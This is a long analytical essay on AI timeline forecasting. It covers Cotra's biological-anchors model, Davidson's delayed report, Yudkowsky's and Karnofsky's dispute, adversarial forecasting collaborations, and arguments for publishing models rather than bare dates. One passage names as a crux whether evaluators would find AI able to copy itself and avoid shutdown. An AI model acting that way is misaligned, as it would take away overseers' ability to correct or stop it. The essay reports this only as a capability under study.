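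One commenter answered by citing a 2016 statement by Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation's work on the subject. Karnofsky put the chance of advanced AI before 2036 above 10 percent, and wrote that this belief was an important reason for giving AI risk as high a priority as he planned to. He had argued publicly, under the foundation's name, for taking a 20-year timeline seriously, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of silence. However, 10 percent is far below the 50 percent that would make 2036 his median estimate.

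Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of evidence in advance. He compared it to an announcement by a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. Someone is urging the passengers into the lifeboats, and just as a few start to pay attention, the man says that, by his expert analysis, the ship has a 10 percent chance of sinking as early as next week. The commenter replied that the man would also have to be one of the main people preparing for an early sinking, because Open Philanthropy had directed most of its AI safety funding at scenarios with earlier AI and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. The commenter called this a "sense" of the funding and had documents for only part of it.

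Such spending would make sense even for a foundation that expected AI late. Suppose it gives early AI a 10 percent chance and must choose between a grant that helps only if AI comes early and one that helps only if it comes late. The early grant is better if it would do more than nine times as much good in an early scenario as the other would in a late one (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). Staff thought early scenarios were easier to influence, partly because fewer people would have time to work on the problem. Grants aimed at early AI therefore weaken the claim that a 30-year median determined the funding, but they don't show that the foundation expected AI early.

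Another commenter accepted Yudkowsky's description of what the foundation believed around 2020, but said it had published its reports to improve discussion, not to promote those beliefs. Only Cotra's report gave a median of about 30 years. Another implied a much later date, and Davidson's 2023 report implied a much earlier one. The commenter doubted that long timelines had much effect on grants for technical research, but did not know how they had affected grants for communication, which are the most relevant to whether the public heard the case for near-term AI. The commenter recalled only that few communication projects were ready for funding in 2020.

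Cotra's publications don't suggest that she was hiding early dates. According to another participant, footnotes in her report mentioned that advisers she respected had shorter timelines. She announced her new median of 2040 in 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Kokotajlo also confirmed that he saw his arguments for early AI as building on her work, but one critic thought his models drew on hers much less than he claimed.

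One participant asked what Yudkowsky had published and said that, as far as they knew, he had never given an official timeline. He had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, and posted a remark in December 2022 that the participant read as implying a median around 2028, but both were partly jokes. The participant argued that readers shouldn't give people more credit for joking predictions than for 100-page reports. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" can be better than saying a lot of wrong things.

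His answer suggests another reason why there were few solid public defences of early dates. Some people who thought Cotra's date was too late also thought nobody could calculate a better one, so they had no rival model to publish or withhold. Yudkowsky had explained at length in public why he thought her method was invalid, and he complained that this had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy. Caution about infohazards would not explain why a public argument was ignored.

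### The timing of Davidson's report

Davidson's model is the most plausible example of a forecast that Open Philanthropy held back. It implied earlier dates than Cotra's, and its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021. The foundation published the report in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT made such dates respectable. A cynic could conclude that the foundation waited until such a forecast was safe to publish.

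One of the foundation's defenders replied that a cautious bureaucracy couldn't have reacted so fast. Within two months, its leaders would have had to notice the change in public mood, revise their strategy and tell the staff. Someone would then have had to remember the unpublished report, polish it and get the communications team to approve it.

A person who had worked on the report recalled that it was essentially final well before ChatGPT. If so, Davidson didn't write or rewrite it in response to ChatGPT. But that also weakens the argument about speed, because a manager who had been holding back a finished report would only have had to approve it, and the foundation wouldn't have needed time to polish it.

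Davidson spent a year on review and revision, which explains most of the delay. He had published two other reports in March and June 2021, so he probably started this one that year. The rest of the delay came between the essentially final version and its release. Nobody has said exactly how long that gap was or what happened in it, but a final round of expert review and editing could easily account for it.

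The delay does not show that the foundation suppressed the report. Proof would require a message or a witness confirming that the foundation held the report because of its conclusion, and neither emerged in the discussion. Even so, readers in 2022 did not have the model. They had Cotra's date of 2052, without the additions that, by *Astral Codex Ten*'s estimate, would have moved it about ten years earlier.

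### How the burden of proof moved

By 2023 some people who worried about AI risk were instead concerned that the public was hearing too much about early dates. One of them warned on the Effective Altruism Forum that the recent campaign to raise awareness might have succeeded too soon. Colleagues outside the field were getting the impression that timelines were short, but the writer thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away. The writer worried that if nothing terrible had happened by 2028, people might remember the warnings of 2023 as a false alarm, just as the risk was becoming acute. Some readers replied that AI would be so impressive by 2028 that few people would see the warnings that way.

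Forecasters with very different views were also willing to publish their dates together. In *AI Timelines*, a debate, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI each gave a median for when AI could do 99 percent of the fully remote jobs people then held. Kokotajlo, who was working at OpenAI, said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. Kokotajlo's estimate was far below the 15 years at which he had earlier said people tended to fall silent.

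Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that even the AI timelines people called "long" had become short. Before ChatGPT, she said, the claim that human-level AI might arrive in the first half of the century was bold and needed strong evidence. She pointed to a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10 percent chance by 2036. At the time, opponents could answer that there was no evidence that very advanced AI would arrive within, say, 30 years.

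A commenter objected that the burden of proof had moved only in the technology circles Toner knew. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them, and they had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter acknowledged that the physicists may not have known the latest systems, but technologists may equally underestimate how hard physics is.

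Publicity for early dates can also hide part of a forecast. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) predicted a backlash if the dates in *AI 2027* passed without incident, and wished that the scenario's authors had warned of this more visibly than in a footnote and a few other places. It added that nobody involved thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was above 95 percent, and that most of the authors probably put the chance of transformative superintelligence before 2045 well below 90 percent. Readers who remember only the title won't know that the forecasts left room for much later dates. Before ChatGPT, readers may instead have missed the early part of some forecasters' distributions.

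In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews (2026) gives a different account of why outsiders dismissed the early case for AI. As a sceptic in 2015, he could imagine self-driving cars, because companies were already testing them, but an AI that could outsmart people seemed altogether different. The case for it depended on abstract reasoning and extrapolation, which he considered unreliable. He still considers such speculation difficult, but thinks it worked "shockingly well" in this case and that much of academia shares his former bias. Matthews had heard enough of the argument to reject it, and he did so because of the type of evidence, not because of secrecy.

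That type of evidence has since changed. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) addressed people who distrust speculation and want clear empirical trends. He agreed that Cotra's model didn't meet their standard, because it relied on a contestable analogy with the brain. He thought METR's measurements came closer, since they track what AI systems can do, though mostly on unusually well-defined tasks. His main evidence was the rapid growth in what customers pay for AI. Very long timelines would require this growth to slow dramatically, and he placed the burden of proof on anyone who expected such a slowdown.

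Schubert also discussed evidence against his view. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, economists predicted growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, even if AI progressed rapidly until 2030. He gave their forecast less weight because he suspected they hadn't thought much about AI's effect on growth. He also accepted that new technical obstacles or political intervention could delay AI.

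Yarrow Bouchard, who had earlier criticised the institute's scenario question, replied that Schubert's title overstated his evidence. Bouchard said that AI companies could earn a lot from useful but narrow products, or investors could be funding a bubble, and that neither would lead to AGI soon. Bouchard also argued that nobody should extend a trend without explaining what causes it and why the cause will persist, since extrapolating a car's acceleration would eventually have it travelling faster than light.

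This objection is strong against treating revenue as a forecast of AGI, but weaker against Schubert's narrower claim that sceptics now need an argument too. Anyone who expects revenue growth to level off is also making a prediction, and should be able to say what will cause that. Until someone supplies a causal account, the trend is much better evidence that AI spending will rise over the next few years than it is for any particular date for TAI.

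To show how unusual the trend was, another commenter cited Anthropic's revenue, which had tripled in one quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply it about 80-fold over a full year. Its annualized revenue was reportedly close to $45 billion in early May. The commenter expected growth to slow within months, but thought that in a year Anthropic would rival the largest technology companies and still be more than doubling its revenue annually. The commenter considered this growth "strongly suggestive" that TAI was imminent, but not proof.

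## The case for publishing: what public discussion loses without the model

People who want timeline models published argue that a model lets readers who doubt a forecast find the input they dispute, change it and see how far the date moves. If they are given just a date, such as 2040, they can only say they doubt it. Cotra's spreadsheet has let readers change the inputs since 2020. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where visitors can enter their own parameters into Davidson's model.

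### The comparison with climate models

In a comment on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, Kokotajlo called the report the best thing anyone had written on the subject and compared its framework to the models climate scientists use. He ranked three other methods below it: extrapolating from past temperatures or past AI performance, listing factors that might speed up or slow down warming or AI progress, and polling people with vaguely related credentials. With a model of the mechanism, researchers can answer questions they can't answer with these methods, such as what happens if emissions fall or if companies stop increasing their training budgets.

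Kokotajlo thought that even people who reject Cotra's emphasis on compute could use her framework. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can put most of the probability on very high compute requirements, then replace her rate of algorithmic progress with their own estimate of how quickly developers will gather better data. He also criticised people who simply average the date from Cotra's model with a date from another method, such as a trend in economic growth. He wanted everyone to start from a variation on her model and adjust it for whatever it leaves out.

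He went too far when he suggested that the model hardly assumes anything. A doubter who thinks no amount of compute can make up for missing data has to enter an enormous compute requirement to stand for "never", and the model's chip prices and training budgets then stop mattering. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the model would then be harder to use and its results more boring. Even so, the doubter has told other readers which input they reject and what they would replace it with.

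The team behind *AI 2027*, which includes Kokotajlo, defended its own model more modestly. A critic complained that the parameters were guesses nobody could reproduce, and compared the team to hypothetical climate researchers who model carbon as at least twice as harmful from 2028 because they think this might be happening on Jupiter. One of the forecasters replied that forecasting AGI is important, and that nobody can account for all the significant factors without estimating several parameters by intuition. The forecaster argued that publishing the attempt still improves public understanding and shows the team's reasons more clearly than a vague justification without a model would.

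The forecaster conceded that climate is much easier to model quantitatively, which limits Kokotajlo's comparison. Physicists can measure how much heat carbon dioxide traps, but nobody can measure whether training a transformative model takes as much compute as evolution did. So the comparison supports giving readers a model they can change, but not trusting its output as much as a climate projection. The critic did not object to publishing such models, but complained that the team had put assumptions that largely determined the date in appendices, without showing how changing them affected the result.

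The AI Futures Project's later revisions are good evidence that a model makes a change of mind easier to follow. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. Three months later, the project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The reasons it gave included a new version of METR's time horizon data and results for newly tested models. By contrast, Metaculus's median date for AGI moved decades earlier, but nobody can trace that change to particular inputs.

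### Disagreements that discussion doesn't resolve

Forecasters who exchange only conclusions and prose can argue for a long time without agreeing. The clearest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, or by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

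By the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the sceptics and fallen from 25 to 20 percent among the worried participants. Even this small change owed little to the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they remained so far apart. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in the earlier and larger XPT.

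Dan Schwarz, a co-founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, bets that the two sides would have converged more if they had used Davidson's model or others like it, such as Joe Carlsmith's, which divides the risk from AI into six components. In *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (2024), he points out that participants in the 2023 project spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half per question. He searched the institute's 150-page report for the quantitative models he admires and found two references, both to a podcast appearance by Davidson.

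This is a conjecture, and Schwarz has a commercial interest in it, since his company builds forecasts around explicit models. The project's results also give some reason to doubt it. Both groups already thought AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the median probability was 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent in the worried group), so a compute-based model could have done little to bring them together on that point. They disagreed much more about what would follow. When the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, and how well society would respond. Carlsmith's model addresses such questions, but it is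 a theoretical argument with many steps, and the sceptics distrusted arguments of that kind.

Shared models haven't produced agreement on dates. Hobbhahn and Astral Codex Ten both started from Cotra's model and ended up almost thirty years apart, though readers can at least see which inputs separate them. Scientists who run studies jointly with their opponents report similarly mixed results. In the survey in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said no one's had, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Some of the last group had learned when their own intuition held and when their collaborator's did.

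A model can also help opponents choose which near-term events to watch. The institute asked its participants for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates most. Two of its illustrations each use an event with a 20 percent chance of happening. In the first, a worried person who gives a 25 percent chance of catastrophe would drop to 6.2 percent if the event happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't. In the second, a sceptic at 1 percent would rise to 3.37 percent if the event happened and drop to 0.41 percent if it didn't.

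Suppose both have the same event in mind. The gap between them shrinks from 24 percentage points to about 3 if it happens and grows to about 29 if it doesn't. Weighted by probability, those gaps average 24 points, so the expected gap is unchanged. If the same person's estimate stays higher in either case, the two can expect to converge only if they also disagree about how likely the event is.

The best crux the institute identified was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap in expectation. People with different compute-based models often disagree much more sharply about the near future, as Cotra and the XPT's superforecasters did about the cost of the largest training run by 2025.

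### How copied forecasts come to look like agreement

Both groups in the 2023 project also named their own peers changing their minds as an informative crux. The Forecasting Research Institute suspects that participants mostly saw such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. That is reasonable if the peers have examined the evidence themselves, but misleading if they are relying on each other's opinions.

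Readers who see only forecasts, without the models behind them, can't tell whether the forecasts were made independently, so they don't know how much weight to give them. Suppose five people each publish a median of 2040, and one person's independent estimate typically misses by ten years. If all five worked separately, their average typically misses by 10/√5, or about 4.5 years. If four of them copied the fifth, the average typically misses by ten. A newcomer whose own equally reliable estimate is 2060 should average six estimates in the first case, which gives about 2043, but only two in the second, which gives 2050.

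Now suppose the four did copy, but the newcomer doesn't know this and publishes 2043. A second newcomer, who also independently arrived at 2060, averages that estimate with the six published ones and gets 2043 as well. The public now sees seven forecasts between 2040 and 2043, but only three people did independent work, and their independent estimates average 2053.

If the five had published models, the newcomers could have noticed that all five took the compute requirement from one source. The problem also affects more experienced people. Cotra has written that she now defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, because they have more hands-on experience with the latest systems. Anyone who treats her current view and theirs as independent will count some evidence twice. Modellers also copy inputs, but readers of a published model can see this. For example, the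 institute kept Cotra's compute requirement for its calculation with superforecasters' growth rates.

### Undetected errors and the habit of secrecy

Readers can also find mistakes in a published model, as an outside critic did with the one behind *AI 2027*. An AI alignment researcher who had once favoured strict rules on information hazards turned against them partly because secrecy prevents this kind of correction. People had often told the researcher about ideas they considered extremely dangerous to share, but many of these had been in the machine learning literature for years, with mixed evidence that they worked. The people who came up with them had rarely checked, since a long literature search seems pointless for an idea they don't plan to pursue. Even an idea missing from the literature may have been tried without success, because researchers seldom publish experiments that didn't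 work.

In the researcher's account, secrecy then becomes a habit because it brings status. A person who claims to have a dangerous idea seems clever and responsible, and nobody can dispute the claim without seeing the idea. Inside an organisation, access to secrets marks rank, and a leader can avoid questions by saying the reasons are too dangerous to explain. The researcher doubted that a panel of trusted insiders would solve this, because it would have too many ideas to judge and would exclude most of the people who could improve them.

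This is one researcher's experience, without named cases, and it mostly concerns techniques for building AI. The sample is skewed because the researcher could only judge secrets that people eventually shared. But a secret timeline model can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a forecaster believes that an unpublished method will halve the compute requirement every year instead of every three years. In the toy example, this moves TAI from about 2032 to 2029. If the method doesn't work on large systems, everyone who adopts the earlier date shares the mistake.

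The researcher would still keep an idea secret if there were strong evidence that it substantially advances AI capabilities and works on real systems at scale, the field didn't already know it, and it had no particular value for safety. A compute-based model made from public data wouldn't qualify, because it contains no technique that could be run on real systems. These conditions don't address the worries about investment and races, so they can't settle the whole question for a forecaster who shares those worries.

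### What policymakers and other outsiders can assess

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute argued that congressional hearings and workshops on AI risk depend on forecasts that hardly anyone states. He wanted to publish the probabilities that experts and accurate forecasters give, so that other people could say where they start from. A table of bare forecasts is enough for that, but it doesn't help a legislator choose between two very different figures.

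Schwarz thinks forecasts given without reasons put off academics, journalists and executives as well as the public. He quotes *The Economist*'s view that forecasting will need to be explainable as well as accurate to last, and the economist Tyler Cowen's demand for peer-reviewed models from people who predict that AI will destroy humanity. According to Schwarz, Good Judgment, the Swift Centre and Samotsvety already explain their forecasts privately to paying clients.

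A commenter on his essay replied that explanations take a lot of work and that numbers alone are often useful. People rely on weather forecasts without understanding how meteorologists make them, and a large shift in Metaculus's date for AGI can inform someone who wouldn't adopt the date itself. But the weather comparison depends on a track record. Schwarz gives Metaculus's average Brier penalty on AI questions as 0.182, against 0.11 overall and 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. The 0.182 covers only questions with known answers, and no forecast of when TAI will arrive has come true yet.

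A single probability also hides how much of the uncertainty is ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die. You know that one of its six sides has a star, and three others might have one. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether one could come up, you might answer 4/6. CSET argues that ignorance is the main form of uncertainty in AI risk, and that decision-makers who care about the outcome need to know the difference. A forecaster who publishes only "40 percent by 2035" leaves this information out, but one with a model can run it with the lowest and highest plausible values of each input and report both dates.

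Publishing a model doesn't guarantee that outsiders can assess it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's model found the number of parameters overwhelming and felt they had to trust whoever had estimated them. The team replied that its website has five sliders for the parameters that matter most. A legislator's adviser might work through five sliders, but would still need help to judge whether the team had built the right model.

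### Whether the detail changes any decision

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close, and that a strong plan shouldn't depend on every new estimate. She had seen people give up projects that might peak in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out worse. They treated the median date as a deadline, although their original projects would have done some good before then and AI could easily arrive later. She accepted that a careful estimate can be worth making to guide one's own work and for outreach, and gave *AI 2027* as an example.

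Several readers replied with decisions that timelines do change. One, who posts as tlevin, listed five questions that better forecasts would help to answer:

1. Will the current US administration make the most important decisions about transformative AI? This affects everyone's political strategy, including that of PauseAI.
2. Will the people who make those decisions remember what others said in 2025? If so, public communication is worth more compared with research.
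3. Will the decisions come so soon that going to graduate school means missing them?
4. Should philanthropists spend their money now or later?
5. Will the most transformative systems resemble today's? If they won't, current technical safety research is worth less.

Another reader, OscarD, gave an example of the first. Someone who wants to specialise in influencing one American party should favour the Republicans more if TAI is likely to arrive before the next presidential term begins in January 2029. If the chance of that is p, and each party has an even chance of holding the presidency afterwards, then the chance that a Republican is president when TAI arrives is p + 0.5 × (1 − p). This is 55 percent if p is 10 percent, and 75 percent if p is 50 percent.

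Elmore agreed that some people don't yet know what they need to know, but thought timelines were a poor way to persuade them, because timelines cause panic and invite quibbles about the forecast. tlevin answered that specific dates might also help people who feel that nothing can be done, and that timeline models sometimes give later dates than the mood at AI companies suggests.

Elmore's argument is stronger for small revisions. David Manheim, another participant, pointed out that if a country faces 90 percent unemployment or an existential risk, it needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven. A different reader thought the difference between two, five and twenty years mattered, but finer distinctions usually didn't. But published forecasts still differ by much more than two years. When Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil debated timelines, their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away.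 A philanthropist or a student would act very differently if they expected 4 years rather than 40.

Most of the replies to Elmore support publishing forecasts more than publishing models. A distribution alone would answer the first four of tlevin's questions. The fifth requires some account of how TAI comes about, because systems built by scaling up current methods will resemble today's much more than systems that depend on new algorithms. For the other four, a model helps readers first decide whether to plan around 4, 13 or 40 years.

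### Releasing part of a model

A forecaster who accepts some of these arguments but still worries about harm could ask for review before publication. Such a review could reduce a problem that *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes. When several people can each release the same information, the one most optimistic about its effects decides for everyone. If ten people have similar models, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that release is safe, the chance that at least one will release is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

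This problem disappears if the ten discuss the question and reach a shared estimate. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, sufficiently rational people can avoid it even without talking by allowing for it in advance, as careful bidders at an auction lower their bids because the winner has often overestimated the prize. But individual errors can also keep a harmless model secret. If ten reviewers each have a veto and a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting, they will block such a model 65 percent of the time. Review is therefore safer if the reviewers judge collectively and none of them can stop publication alone.

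The forecaster could also publish ranges for the parameters and leave out the techniques behind them. In the toy example, suppose the forecaster expects the compute requirement to halve every two to four years because of a secret method. Publishing this range without naming the method gives readers dates from early 2031 to late 2032, only about a year and a half apart. Readers lose little precision, but they can't check whether the method justifies the range. Ranges are also more honest when the forecaster has no reason to prefer one value to another. In the exchange over *AI 2027*, one participant recommended that a modeller who can't choose between 40 and 50 as a median report the whole range.

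A confidential auditor would see the full model, including the hidden part, test the code and report any errors, much like the arbiters proposed in the discussion of Taylor's essay. Readers would also want to know how sensitive the date is to each input, but the auditor would have to be careful about disclosing this. Anyone who knew the date, its sensitivity to the compute requirement and the public data on affordable compute could work out a secret requirement, much as they could from the other three parts of the toy model.

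## The case against relying on detailed models, and the replies

A long, careful model can mislead readers more than a bare date, because they may trust the detail even when the most important input is a guess. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this complaint about Cotra's model in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), and thought "I don't know" was a better answer than her median of about 2050.

### Yudkowsky's argument

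Yudkowsky assumed that the date of AGI depends on three quantities: the computing power available each year, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first. The second is hard to measure, and he thought they knew almost nothing about the third. Without all three, they can't calculate a date. He illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the minimum IQ today.

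Forecasters can reply that exponential growth makes large errors tolerable. In the dialogue, this reply comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. His character says that an error of three orders of magnitude would shift his date by only ten years. Similarly, in the toy example, each extra order of magnitude of required compute adds 1.7 years. But this reply holds only if the estimate at least roughly measures the right quantity, and Yudkowsky denied that it does.

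Yudkowsky argued that the human brain can't supply the missing figure, because AI systems use computation so differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that mistake because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, and he thought comparing their compute seemed reasonable only because of this ignorance.

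Compute is a better guide than watts in that AI performance has risen fairly regularly with training compute, as Whitfill and colleagues found in two families of models. But forecasters can't tell from this how far along the curve transformative AI lies, so Yudkowsky's third quantity is still missing.

Yudkowsky also thought the model's dates would predictably be too late. Researchers keep learning and look for the easiest route to their goal, so the compute needed to build AGI with known methods falls over time. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three and a half years. Yudkowsky replied that researchers would switch to different methods instead of running the same one more efficiently.

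He tested Cotra's assumption by applying it to the past. By his estimate, it implied that algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone with 50 times the compute should be able to match the AI of 2021 using only the techniques of 2006. He found this implausible, because researchers in 2006 were only just learning how to train networks more than a few layers deep, and extra compute did little to improve results with the old methods.

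Yudkowsky's last premise was that similar forecasts had failed before. Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, and expected human-level AI when supercomputers matched it. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Around 2006, somebody on the internet instead estimated the computation performed by evolution, and got roughly 10⁴³ operations. Cotra then estimated the computation needed to train a network the size of a brain. Yudkowsky thought each new forecaster had corrected the previous one's choice of quantity but kept the same faulty method. He also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that people always predict human-level AI is 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast, with a median of about 2050, fitted the rule.

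Yudkowsky thought Cotra's wide ranges and several alternative calculations would make matters worse by giving the whole report more authority. He had recently met an effective altruist who was puzzled, and even offended, that he hadn't moved his own estimate towards Open Philanthropy's. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates how a published model can become the default view that others must justify rejecting.

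One argument for such deference is that anyone unsure of an early date should spread their probability more widely, which moves the median later. Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would justify a median 50,000 years away. That would spread the probability even more widely, but it implies about 99 percent confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, and few people would consider that much confidence humble.

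### Why he preferred not to name a year

Yudkowsky gave several reasons for not naming a year. He feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions, and that he would rely on them instead. He thought naming particular years harmed clear thinking, and he had found that timelines were bad for people's mental health. He also avoided drawing attention to techniques he considered promising. His example of a possible advance was "mixture-of-experts", a way of training a network in separate parts, and he said he would not have mentioned it if he had expected it to work.

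Yudkowsky recommended a plan that would work with two years' warning or less, rather than giving a date. This is useful advice for someone preparing an emergency response, but it doesn't tell a philanthropist how much to spend this decade. Yudkowsky accepted that anyone who makes plans acts as if some years are more likely than others, whether or not they state the probabilities. He admitted that his own behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050.

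Others have therefore inferred dates for him. Astral Codex Ten pointed to his half-joking bet on 2030, and Holden Karnofsky read the dialogue as implying a median between 2025 and 2040. Readers who rely on such hints get a bare forecast that he hasn't endorsed, so his reticence doesn't prevent the deference he objected to.

He had been more specific as a teenager in 1999, when he wrote that the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control was 2020. He later thought that making an error he could notice had helped him more than protecting himself with a wide distribution would have. That is a good argument for publishing dates, and it applies to his later views too.

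The dialogue also combines two separate claims, that the model is uninformative and that its dates are too late. The imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that Yudkowsky can't hold both. He grants that the objection has some merit, and revises his position to say that the model reveals very little and that, separately, his own view of AI implies earlier dates. His argument about the three quantities supports only the first claim. Readers have to take the second on trust, because he chose not to give the details of his forecast.

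### Karnofsky's reply: a bound instead of a date

Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, replied that Yudkowsky mostly attacked assumptions Cotra had not made. She had calculated when developers could afford one expensive route to transformative AI (TAI), but had not claimed they would take it. If they found a cheaper route first, TAI would arrive earlier. Karnofsky therefore treated her result as a soft upper bound, a date by which TAI would probably have arrived by some route.

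The bound depends on the compute-intensive route working. Yudkowsky suspected it wouldn't. He guessed that a system with GPT-3's architecture would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4, even if developers scaled it up to the size of a brain. Karnofsky thought something close to that architecture was a strong candidate, especially with decades of further work. AI systems have since gone far beyond GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky's view. But developers also changed how they train and run their models, so this isn't a clean test of the architecture.

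Cotra's text only partly supports Karnofsky's reading. She expected the model to err in both directions, so she recommended treating the probabilities as "a rough central estimate". Readers who took 2052 as the middle of her forecast were therefore following her advice.

Karnofsky also doubted that the model pushed people towards 30 years. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had used Cotra's analysis to reach medians of 15 years or less. He thought past forecasts fitted Platt's law poorly. Current forecasts fit it even less well. In 2026 the law would predict AGI around 2056, but most forecasts now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

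Karnofsky was also more impressed by Moravec. If AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, a forecast made in 1988 for 2010 or 2020 was much better than the common view that AGI was too remote to think about. This is a fair defence of the forecast's usefulness, but Moravec could still have been roughly right for the wrong reasons. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had not shown Cotra's model to be correct, and that it offers no argument to change the mind of someone who expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology.

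### The error in Cotra's model

Scott Alexander returned to the dispute in 2026 on Astral Codex Ten, with several years of data on the model's inputs. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's figures, it grew 10.7-fold a year. If growth were constant, closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 22 years at the expected rate, but just under 12 at the measured rate.

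About three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, came from algorithms, which improved by 200 percent a year instead of the 30 percent Cotra had assumed. Cotra's main source was a paper on image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI, partly because researchers could optimize directly for an image benchmark but had no such target for TAI. Later research suggested instead that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet made the easy gains, and Hernandez and Brown had studied an easy task.

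If she had used their rate unchanged, she would have assumed progress of about 68 percent a year, which would have closed only about 30 percent of the gap between her actual assumption and the measured rate, again in orders of magnitude. Most of the error therefore came from the evidence she started with.

Readers could see the weakness from the start, because Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic trends and expected many people to change her figure. Hobbhahn changed it in 2022. The blogger nostalgebraist also noted how little research supported the figure, while complaining more broadly that a model with many parts may depend on only one or two of them. He was more worried about her assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper.

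Both sides can claim some support from this. Cotra misjudged the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had called hard to measure, and the error was in the direction he predicted. In the model's defense, Alexander points out that AI has improved without the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected, and that the model was easy to repair. John Crox's rerun of Davidson's version gave 2030, which Alexander notes matches current opinion. But current opinion comes partly from models like this one, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

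Alexander also warned against finding reassurance in uncertainty. If a model may be wrong, AI could arrive earlier than it predicts as well as later, so rejecting the model is no reason to assume that nothing unusual will happen. Yudkowsky would agree, since he never meant "I don't know" to imply "not soon".

### The 2026 rejoinder

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that Alexander let Cotra off too lightly. It compares her method to Fermi estimation, in which someone multiplies several rough guesses to estimate an unknown quantity. If there are five guesses, each typically off by a factor of two, some of the errors cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of four or five. But this works only if every guess is about a quantity the estimator roughly understands. If one of them is meaningless, so is the result. (To illustrate the method, the post tries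 to estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States, and misses by a factor of ten.)

The post's main example is the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms do more than 90 percent of the computation. It argues that the computing done by individual worms has no bearing on how humans evolved, so Cotra should have dropped the anchor. Alexander had replied that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one would hardly change the median. The post compares this to an economist telling a prime minister that the two extreme scenarios in a growth forecast, the return of Christ and helpful aliens, cancel out, which would make the prime minister start to doubt the rest of the forecast.

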